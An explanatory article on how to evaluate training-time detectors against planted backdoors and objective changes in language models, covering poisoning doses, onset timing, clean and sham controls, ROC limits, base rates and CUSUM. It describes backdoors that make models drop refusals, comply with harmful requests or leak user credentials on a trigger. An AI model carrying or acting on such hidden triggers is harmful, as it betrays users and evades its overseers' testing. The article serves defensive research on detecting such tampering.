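# Testing training-time detectors on runs with planted backdoors and objective changes

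## Training checkpoints, backdoors and the signals that might reveal them

A developmental detector measures saved copies of a neural network from successive points in its training and raises an alarm when those measurements change in a specified way. Some researchers in AI safety hope that such detectors will show when a model learned something its developers did not want, such as a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted through the training data. One way to test this is to plant something unwanted at a recorded step and check whether the detector flags that step. Researchers also have to run the same detector on training runs with nothing planted, because networks change abruptly for ordinary reasons too.

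### Loss, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss measures how poor these predictions are. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so it is near zero when that probability was high and large when it was very low. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At each step, the training program averages the loss over a batch of text, adjusts the weights slightly to lower that average, and moves on to the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. The loss curve plots the average loss against the number of steps, and it slopes gently downward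 for most of a run.

During training, the program periodically saves the model's weights as a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete working model from that point in the run, which researchers can measure, prompt, or train further. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their review of research on model internals, that public model families with intermediate checkpoints, such as Pythia, have made it possible to study whole training runs systematically.

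Training usually has at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it trains for a much shorter time on selected examples, often to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Unwanted material can enter at either stage, because anyone can edit parts of the web and developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors.

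### Backdoors and changed objectives

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can install one by adding doctored examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this while pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

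Standard evaluations can easily miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it. Someone who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, and the attack success rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched.

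The second kind of change is to the objective, meaning the behaviour that training pushes the model towards. It need not involve a trigger or new inputs. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built pairs of fine-tuning runs with the same harmful prompts and harmless examples, in the same order and with the same random seed. In one run of each pair the model learned to comply with the harmful prompts, and in the other it learned to refuse them, so inspecting the prompts alone would not distinguish the two runs.

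A planted event is a backdoor or new objective that experimenters introduce at a recorded training step. A clean run has no planted events.

### An ordinary transition: induction heads

Clean runs also change suddenly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed one well-studied change, the formation of induction heads, through the training of 34 transformers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head finds the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the position after it, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer never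 forms induction heads.

The practical effect is on in-context learning, by which Olsson and colleagues mean that a model predicts better as it gets further into a passage. They measured it as the average loss on the 50th token minus the average loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of the run, in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 nats means roughly that the right token gets one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump, where the loss fell visibly faster than before or after. In large models all this happened 1–2% of the way through training, and no scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings coincided with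 it.

The loss on individual tokens shows more than the average loss does. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursley" once it had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The loss curve averages these improvements and setbacks over a huge number of tokens, so only widespread changes show up. Barez and colleagues conclude that most transitions are too small to see on the curve, and that a smooth curve is not evidence that nothing happened.

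Induction heads and the gain in in-context learning appeared together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, which normally takes two. One-layer models then gained the in-context learning they had lacked, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. Removing the induction heads from small trained models also removed much of their in-context learning. The evidence for the largest models is weaker because it is mostly correlational, with as few as 15 checkpoints per run, and something else could have caused both changes.

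This example is awkward for anyone building a backdoor detector because the transition is benign, even though it is large, abrupt and visible in the model's behaviour, internals and loss curve at once. A rule that raised an alarm here would have detected a real change in the model but would be wrong to treat it as a sign of a backdoor.

### The hope behind developmental interpretability

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out developmental interpretability as a research programme, with induction heads as one of two main motivating examples. They proposed to study how a network's structure forms, somewhat as a developmental biologist studies an embryo. Their working hypothesis was that enough of this structure forms in distinct transitions to make transitions the natural unit of study. They looked for tools in singular learning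 theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different weight settings produce the same function. In that theory, learning can jump between qualitatively different solutions, and certain measurable quantities should reveal the jumps.

The practical aim was to detect when a structural change happens and trace it to a subset of the weights, so that evaluators know when and where to look. Hoogland and colleagues wrote that, at best, developers could intervene before misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness formed, or abort the training run when they saw the transition.

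They listed several ways the programme might fail, two of which correspond to errors a detector could make. Only a small fraction of the important structures may form in transitions, in which case a detector of transitions would miss most of them. Or transitions might happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to triage them, and the detector would raise alarms almost constantly too. There is also a theoretical gap, because singular learning theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, whereas a real training run follows one path through the space of weights. The claim that the abrupt changes people see in practice are transitions in the theory's sense was a conjecture.

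John Wentworth, commenting on the post, thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. Between transitions a model changes slowly, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond. At a transition, he wrote, "extrapolation fails rapidly". Developers therefore most need to detect the sudden changes, even if much else develops gradually. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that if a capability can appear after a little more training, a clean safety test on an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the final model.

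This argument works well for capabilities that anyone can test for, but less well for backdoors. Wentworth's watcher can follow slow changes because they show in behaviour, but a watcher without the trigger cannot see a backdoor develop, whether it forms slowly or quickly. If it forms gradually, there may be no sudden internal change to detect either. The case for applying developmental detectors to planted backdoors therefore also assumes that learning the backdoor changes the model abruptly enough to stand out from everything else it is learning at the time, an assumption that only experiments can settle.

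Internal signals may give advance notice of a transition. When a reader asked about this, Daniel Murfet, one of the post's four authors, replied that performance on training and test data lags behind transitions. He added that in the team's limited experience, for example with toy models, the learning coefficient from singular learning theory seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way. Some later findings suggest the same of other internal measurements. Barez and colleagues describe a study of language models in which attention patterns that track syntax formed before accuracy on a grammar test improved.

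### Three signals, two measurements

A developmental detector could measure three main signals at each checkpoint. A loss kink is a sudden change in the slope of the loss curve, such as the bump that appears when induction heads form. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. In Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland presents it as a measure of a model's complexity. A representation shift is a change between checkpoints in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) or in the weight directions that produce them.

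Two measurements determine whether any of these is useful for finding planted changes. The hit rate is the share of planted events that the detector flags within a stated window. The false-alarm rate is how often it fires where nobody planted anything. Both are needed, since a detector that fired at every checkpoint would have a perfect hit rate.

A backdoor detector can look reliable until it is tested on clean models trained with different settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that detects backdoors in finished models from the change fine-tuning makes to their weights. With the threshold set at the highest score among a group of clean models, it flagged every backdoor in the paper. However, the clean models behind the original false-alarm figure all shared one training recipe. When the researchers tested six clean models trained with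 a quarter of the learning rate, two crossed the threshold, with scores 1.05 and 1.06 times its value. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the statistic still caught every backdoored model in that test.

Researchers have rarely measured both the hits and the false alarms of a signal tracked during training. Souly and colleagues tracked how their backdoors developed during training, but they were studying the attack and not a detector. Olsson and colleagues examined transitions closely in runs with no planted event. Bao and colleagues came closer to measuring both, since they scored models with planted harmful objectives alongside harmless controls and separated the two well. But they compared each finished model's total weight change with that of reference models whose objectives they knew. Their result is therefore much more informative about whether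 a harmful objective leaves a detectable trace in the weights than about whether anyone could have detected it as it developed.

The LLC has the closest ties to the founding programme, but the evidence for it, too, is "largely retrospective", as Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Researchers find changes in the LLC and match them to known events after training has ended. At that point, nobody had yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of changes in behaviour, because researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then search the saved checkpoints for its beginnings. Planted events allow a stricter test even with saved checkpoints, because one group can plant the change and keep the date secret while another fixes the detector's rule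 and threshold before seeing the run.

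## Planted events and the moment they take effect

Experimenters who plant an event choose its content, which is what the model should learn, such as writing gibberish after a trigger, and its dose, which is the number of doctored examples. They also choose its timing, by placing those examples in one block, in phases that alternate with clean data, or throughout the run. The event can enter during pretraining, fine-tuning or distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Experimenters can record all these choices before the run begins, but they can't know then when the model will start to behave differently, or whether it ever will.

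### Data onset and behavioural onset

A planted event has two onsets. Data onset is the step when the planted data or objective first enters training. Behavioural onset is the later step when the model's behaviour first changes.

A backdoor can take effect long after training on it begins, and the change can be sudden. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a form of distillation in which a student model writes its own answers and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. The teacher had a backdoor: it refused to answer when an image contained a faint patch of texture. They mixed images with that patch into the student's training data. In one pair of models, the student's average attack success rate was still zero at step 150, then about 90% at step 200 and nearly 100% by step 300. In another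 pair, the jump came between steps 350 and 400. They attribute the jump to a feedback loop. At first the student almost never writes a refusal, so the teacher's preference for refusing has little effect. As refusals become slightly more likely, the student writes more of them, and training reinforces each one.

Suppose a test on the first of these runs counts an alarm as correct if it falls within 100 steps of the event. An alarm at step 20 is a hit if the event is data onset, but a false alarm if the event is behavioural onset, which came somewhere between steps 150 and 200. An alarm at step 120 is too late to be a hit for data onset, but it gives useful early warning of the behaviour. Data onset matters to a developer who wants to find and remove bad data, and behavioural onset matters to one who wants to halt a run before the behaviour appears. Researchers can reasonably report results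 for both, but they have to choose the main one before they see the alarms, because otherwise they could score almost any alarm as a success.

The measured onset of a behaviour also depends on how often and how sensitively experimenters test for it. Fu and colleagues tested the students every 50 steps, so they know each onset only to within 50 steps, and they warn that wider intervals can miss the rapid rise. They also summed the probabilities that the student assigned to tokens that open a refusal. On images with the patch, this total began to rise while the attack success rate was still close to zero. A detector that fires before the attack success rate moves may therefore fire no earlier than a more sensitive test of the same behaviour. To show that an internal signal precedes the behaviour, researchers would need to compare it with the token probabilities as well as the finished answers.

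A backdoor can be planted in one stage of training and take effect in another. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned documents into pretraining, then used only clean data to fine-tune the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger would appear. The backdoor took effect once clean fine-tuning had taught them that format. The largest model then produced the planted command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92% of prompts containing the more effective of two triggers.

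An alarm during that fine-tuning would be very late measured from data onset but on time measured from behavioural onset, although nothing harmful was entering the model at that point. Yet the detector might only be responding to the new format, which a clean model has to learn too. Hu and colleagues trained unpoisoned models in the same way, and these never produced the command, so the poison was responsible for the behaviour. Someone would have to run the detector on both sets of models to find out what triggered an alarm.

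### Poison scattered through a whole run

The pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues is the best-documented case of a planted event with no obvious date. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on twice that amount, for eight set-ups in total. In each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each combination with three random seeds.

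To measure the backdoor, they added the trigger to 300 test passages and had the model continue each one. They compared the perplexity of these continuations with that of continuations written without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and gibberish scores very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

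Souly and colleagues also tracked how the attack developed during training. Halfway through training, two models have been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents, even if one has been trained on twenty times as much clean text. Compared at the same fraction of training, models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar points, especially with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges for all the set-ups overlapped. The backdoor seems to take effect after a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however much ordinary text separates them.

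The dates are nevertheless far apart when measured in tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model sees 250 poisoned documents over 260 billion tokens, or about one per billion, while the smallest model sees them over 12 billion tokens, or one per 48 million. The same count of poisoned documents therefore arrives more than twenty times later in the larger run. Giving both models the same window in tokens would make the test much stricter for one than the other, so the window should be a number of poisoned documents or a share of the run.

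It is harder to decide what a detector should mark in such a run. Data onset is a poor target. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the first arrives on average 0.4% of the way through training, leaving almost no clean training to use as a baseline. Poison then keeps arriving at about the same rate, so a detector that compares consecutive checkpoints has no change in the data to find. It is also unreasonable to expect a detector to flag a single document among a billion tokens of other text.

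The remaining option is behavioural onset, which can be located only if the experimenters tested the behaviour often enough. If the attack success rate climbs slowly, the target has to be the whole climb rather than a single step. The speed of the climb depends partly on the training method. Fu and colleagues found that backdoors spread fairly gradually when the student model trained on answers the teacher model had generated in advance, and abruptly when the student trained on answers it generated itself. A detector of sudden changes could therefore catch a backdoor in the second kind of run and miss the same backdoor in the first.

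The attack failed in the models trained with 100 poisoned documents, so these runs have a data onset but no behavioural onset. An alarm on one of them is correct if the event is poison entering the data, but false if the event is the backdoor. It seems best to classify these runs separately as failed insertions. They are still useful, since a detector that fires on them as often as on successful insertions is probably responding to the unusual documents rather than the backdoor. But they can't replace clean runs, and all 72 models were trained with poison.

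### Sharper insertions, and what happens after the poison stops

Souly and colleagues got much more precise dates by resuming the training of an existing model. They restored the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and its original training state from halfway through pretraining, then trained it for up to 300 more steps with the backdoor that switches from English to German. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it immediately. They could not measure when a backdoor for complying with harmful requests takes effect during pretraining, because a model with no safety training will continue harmful text with or without the trigger.

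In these runs, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Attack success again depended on the total number of poisoned samples, and the spacing between poisoned batches made little difference. However, when each poisoned batch contained a larger share of poison, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, but they left this for others to test.

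In the most abrupt insertion, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia checkpoints on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. The checkpoints came from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run, and the learning rate was held constant. The attack success rate was high after four batches in every case. Data onset and behavioural onset were therefore so close that a detector working from saved checkpoints would register them as one event, and it would hardly matter which date was used.

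The drawback of this convenience is that the model saw about 4,100 poisoned sequences in four consecutive updates of 1,024 sequences each, with no ordinary text among them. That is a far larger shock than 250 documents scattered through a whole run. A detector that marks it can find a large, concentrated change, but might not find the scattered version.

A backdoored model keeps changing after the poisoned data stop. Souly and colleagues took three poisoned Pythia models with almost perfect attack success and continued pretraining them on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly in all three, but at different speeds, and one model whose rate fell faster at first had a higher rate than another after 3,000 steps. After the fully poisoned batches, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch language too. Clean training soon removed most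 of this misfiring, but the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. An alarm raised during clean training might therefore reflect a real effect of the planted event, so a test needs a record of when the poison ended and how the behaviour changed afterwards.

### Insertions during fine-tuning

The best-known backdoors inserted by fine-tuning are those in the sleeper-agent models of 2024, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained to behave harmfully when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. These backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models, so later researchers had reason to look for ways to detect backdoors instead of relying on ordinary training to remove them.

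Fine-tuning runs are short and inexpensive, so experimenters can repeat them many times and vary where they place the planted examples. The number of examples needed depends on that placement. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, with the poisoned examples either shuffled through the run or kept to its beginning or end. When the learning rate stayed constant, about 100 poisoned examples at the end were enough. When the learning rate declined during the run, as it often does in practice, poison at the end failed because the last updates were too small. When the poison came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack success rate down to nearly zero. A final model can therefore be close to harmless even if a planted event took effect earlier in its run.

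*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes by far the largest collection of such insertions, about 800 backdoored models fine-tuned from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, some made it label harmful prompts as safe, and others made it write negatively, either in general or about one named person.

In a post about the work, Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if it preserves the model's capabilities and its otherwise reasonable behaviour. A model that lost either would fail an ordinary audit, and nobody would deploy it. They add that a defender cannot find such a backdoor without knowing what it is for, partly because it leaves no trace until the trigger appears. That is true of behaviour almost by definition, but the backdoor may still leave traces in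 weights and activations, which developmental detectors depend on.

Many of the insertions did not meet these criteria very well. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of matched clean models, but accuracy on one of them, the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10 points. It fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in models trained to write negatively. The models also became easier to jailbreak, or get to comply with requests they should refuse. Hughes and colleagues tested thousands of random tokens on one Llama model with an anti-refusal backdoor, adding one at a time to harmful prompts. The median token jailbroke the model 53% of the time.

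These side effects make planted events too easy to detect. If cheap fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals in general, a signal may shift because of that damage, and researchers would wrongly credit the detector with finding the backdoor. A more careful attacker could cause less damage. Whether planted events resemble real ones is a larger problem, but side effects can mislead even researchers who only want to know what a detector found in their own experiment.

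### Controls for a fair test

The basic control is a matched clean run, which starts from the same weights and uses the same ordinary data in the same order, with the same seed and settings, but contains no planted examples. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean counterpart for every configuration. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did the same for a backdoor that makes a software agent leak the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. The clean agent performed ordinary tasks about as well as the poisoned ones and never leaked anything.

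However, leaving out the poisoned examples also shrinks the training set. Pallakonda and colleagues trained their clean agent only on the ordinary half of the conversations, so its training data differed from the poisoned agents' in amount as well as content. A developmental detector could pick up the difference in amount.

A sham insertion deals with this problem. The experimenters insert harmless content using the same procedure, at the same step and in the same dose. For the gibberish backdoor, a sham might consist of 250 documents that contain the trigger followed by normal text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows why the extra run is worthwhile. In 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, the activations changed so distinctively that an automated investigator could identify the subject, even from activations on unrelated text. These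 traces were far stronger than those of ordinary chat fine-tuning. A detector could therefore separate backdoored runs from clean ones perfectly by responding only to the narrowness of some of the data, and only a sham would expose the mistake.

Bao and colleagues came close to a sham insertion by building matched pairs in which a model learns either to comply with harmful prompts or to refuse them. The pairs rule out the prompts as the source of any difference, but other features of the answers could still be the source, since the refusals followed a fixed rule and may have been less varied than the harmful responses. Bao and colleagues did check that text length did not explain their result.

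For a backdoor, the most demanding sham would be a harmless trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that an ordinary model already has countless harmless triggered behaviours, such as responding in Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so. Experimenters could plant a new one, such as answering in rhyme when the prompt contains a nonsense phrase. A detector that fires equally on this and on a malicious backdoor is detecting that the model has learned a conditional behaviour. That may still be useful, but models learn many such behaviours in normal fine-tuning, so the detector would fire often.

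Each of these runs also needs to be repeated with several seeds, because chance can decide whether an insertion works. Pallakonda and colleagues carried out 161 fine-tuning runs with different numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples. They counted a backdoor as installed when it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts. None installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the outcome was most uncertain just above that number. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed had final training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

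The choice of poisoned examples also matters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes 30 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, some random selections produced an effective backdoor and others did not. The critical dose was about 20 examples in that study and at least 750 for the credential-leaking agent, so experimenters have to find the dose with pilot runs rather than borrow it from another study.

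The random seed also affects when a backdoor takes effect. In one of Fu and colleagues' settings, the attack success rate at step 400 averaged 26.5% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 45.8 points. Those figures fit only if one student had reached about 79% and the other two were still near zero, so the average describes none of the three. Researchers therefore need to date behavioural onset separately in each run before comparing it with an alarm.

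All of this relies on checking the model's behaviour to confirm that the event took effect. In the collection by Hughes and colleagues, the strongest backdoor for negative writing worked on 85% of triggered prompts in a 4-billion-weight model but only 5% in a 7-billion-weight one. If experimenters labelled both models as backdoored because of their training data, they would count a detector's failure to flag the second as a miss, even though there was hardly anything to detect.

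The check should include prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones in the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, the agents often leaked credentials on ordinary requests too. Only 7 of the 27 backdoors installed in those runs misfired less than 2% of the time, compared with 31 of 36 where poisoned examples did not outnumber ordinary ones. An agent that leaks credentials whatever the date has learned a general bad habit that ordinary testing would reveal, and researchers should not count this as a backdoor when they calculate a hit rate.

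## Hits, false alarms and base rates across a training run

Once experimenters know which insertions worked, they can score a detector against them. A typical detector computes a number at each checkpoint, such as how far the activations have moved since the previous one, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. A lower threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, so a hit rate means little without the threshold and the false-alarm rate.

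The per-checkpoint false-alarm rate is the share of clean checkpoints at which the detector fires, and the per-run rate is the share of clean runs in which it fires at least once. A developer who has to halt training and investigate after an alarm needs the per-run rate. The detection delay is the number of steps or checkpoints from the onset of the data or the behaviour, whichever the researchers chose, to the first alarm after it.

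Researchers have to say what counts as an alarm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner with three verdicts: clean, suspicious and backdoored. In a small test, it labelled all three backdoored models as backdoored and all five clean ones as suspicious. If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the scanner made no errors. If "suspicious" also counts, it raised a false alarm on every clean model, and someone would have to review them all.

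### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An area of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means it separates planted cases from clean ones perfectly.

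A detector can have a high area under the ROC curve and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 5% of clean checkpoints, perhaps those near ordinary transitions, score higher than every planted event, and the other 95% score lower. The area is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch even one planted event also flags at least 5% of clean checkpoints. That is at least 50 false alarms in a clean run with 1,000 checkpoints.

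The area under the ROC curve averages over all false-alarm rates, including those too high to accept. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticized this averaging in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which studies attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple attack guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the example is low. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of training and other examples, but did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%.

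Two methods with the same area under the ROC curve can also differ greatly at the low false-alarm rates that matter. In one comparison on image classifiers in *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks both had an area of 0.81. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, one identified 0.11% of the training examples and the other 2.76%, about 25 times as many.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the hit rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports the area under only the low-false-alarm part of the curve and treats the full area as supplementary. Hit rates at low false-alarm rates are hard to measure with small test sets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests that scored a backdoor detector by ROC area, with some groups containing ten poisoned and ten clean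 models. With ten clean models, the smallest measurable false-alarm rate above zero is 10%.

### False alarms over a thousand checkpoints

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per checkpoint produces an average of ten false alarms over a clean run of 1,000 checkpoints. If the errors are independent, the chance that such a run has no false alarms is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run at 10%, the detector could fire on only about 1 in 9,500 clean checkpoints.

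Frequent false alarms also inflate the hit rate. Suppose a test counts any alarm in the 100 checkpoints after a planted event as a hit. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, it would fire in that window 63% of the time even if it did not respond to the event. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how often the detector fires in the same window of matched clean runs and comparing the two rates.

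The errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and an unusual measurement at one often recurs at the next. This correlation doesn't change the average of ten false alarms per run, but it makes the alarms cluster. If they come in bursts of 50 consecutive checkpoints, there is one burst for every five runs on average, and about 18% of clean runs contain at least one. In the extreme case, the detector fires at every checkpoint of one clean run in 100 and never in the other 99, so the per-run false-alarm rate is 1%.

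False alarms can also occur at the same stage in different runs. If a detector fired only when induction heads formed, for ten consecutive checkpoints, its false-alarm rate would again be 1% per checkpoint, but it would raise a false alarm in every clean run that formed them. A per-checkpoint rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any per-run rate from 1% to 100%. Researchers need to measure the per-run rate directly, because they can't calculate it from the per-checkpoint rate without knowing how the errors are related.

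### How many flagged runs are really tampered with

How seriously a developer should take an alarm depends on the detector's per-run hit and false-alarm rates and also on the base rate, the share of all runs that someone has tampered with. Suppose one run in 100 is tampered with, and the detector has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate per run. Among 10,000 runs, 100 are tampered with and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean runs. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged runs, about 8%, have been tampered with. A lecture from UT Austin uses the same figures for attacks on computer networks, where they make about 92% of alarms false.

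Bayes' theorem gives the share of flagged runs that were tampered with as *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When *b* is small, the false-alarm rate affects this share far more than the hit rate does. In the example, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% increases the share only from 8% to 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% increases it to 48%.

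Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a more extreme case: a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusive record, it could flag only about one ordinary record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he expected security staff to start ignoring them. A detector that judges every checkpoint separately has much the same problem.

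The same arithmetic explains why results from balanced test sets look so good. If half the runs in a test are tampered with, the detector in the example is correct for 90% of the runs it flags. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) similarly criticizes reporting the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate, because this also ignores how rare positive cases usually are. Carlini and colleagues prefer those figures partly because they do not depend on the base rate, which is often unknown. Both points are reasonable. The two rates describe the detector, and a developer then has to combine them with an assumed base rate.

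The base rate of one tampered run in 100 is an assumption. An alarm that is right 8% of the time is a poor reason to abandon an expensive pretraining run, but it can still be useful if a second check is cheap. It narrows 10,000 runs to 1,080, and each unflagged run has only about a 0.1% chance of having been tampered with.

### How many clean runs a study needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in a study may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If its true per-run rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/*n*. To show that the per-run rate is below 1%, researchers need about 300 clean runs without a false alarm. If the detector raises a false alarm on one run, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need more than 470 runs.

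Published tests of backdoor detectors can be much smaller. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 finished models with backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 21%. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, the share of flagged models with backdoors could be anywhere from 4% to 100%, even if the measured hit rate of 88% were exact.

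The public PolyPythias collection contains fifty clean pretraining runs, which are enough to bound the false-alarm rate at about 6% per run if none of them sets off the detector. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can produce hundreds of clean runs.

Using 1,000 checkpoints from a single clean run is no substitute for testing separate clean runs, because the checkpoints all share one random seed, one order of data and one set of training settings. They give a lot of information about that run but very little about how often other runs would set off the detector. For the per-run rate, the sample size is one and the upper bound is 95%. The checkpoints also provide fewer than 1,000 independent measurements of the per-checkpoint rate. If errors persist for about 50 checkpoints at a time, the number of independent measurements is closer to 20.

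The runs also need to vary as real ones do. If three hundred runs differ only in their seeds, they bound the false-alarm rate for just one training recipe. Another recipe can still set off the detector, as a lower learning rate did with the fine-tuning detector described earlier.

### The cumulative-sum test

A rule that judges each checkpoint alone can miss a small but lasting change, because no single measurement looks unusual. Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics that aims to detect a change in a stream of measurements as quickly as possible while limiting false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes its main methods, including the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

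The test keeps a running total of the evidence for a change by adding each measurement's log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the measurement's probability after the change to its probability before. It is negative on average before the change and positive on average afterwards. The test resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so a long period before the change does not offset later evidence. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

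For measurements with a normal distribution whose mean may rise, the test reduces, up to a constant factor, to a simple formula:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *y*ₙ − *k*)

Here *y*ₙ is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above the normal mean, and *C*₀ is zero. The constant *k* is usually half the size of the shift the user wants to detect.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, applies this to simulated data. The mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth measurement on, and *k* is 0.5.

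| Measurement | Value (*y*) | Running total (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (mean has risen) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
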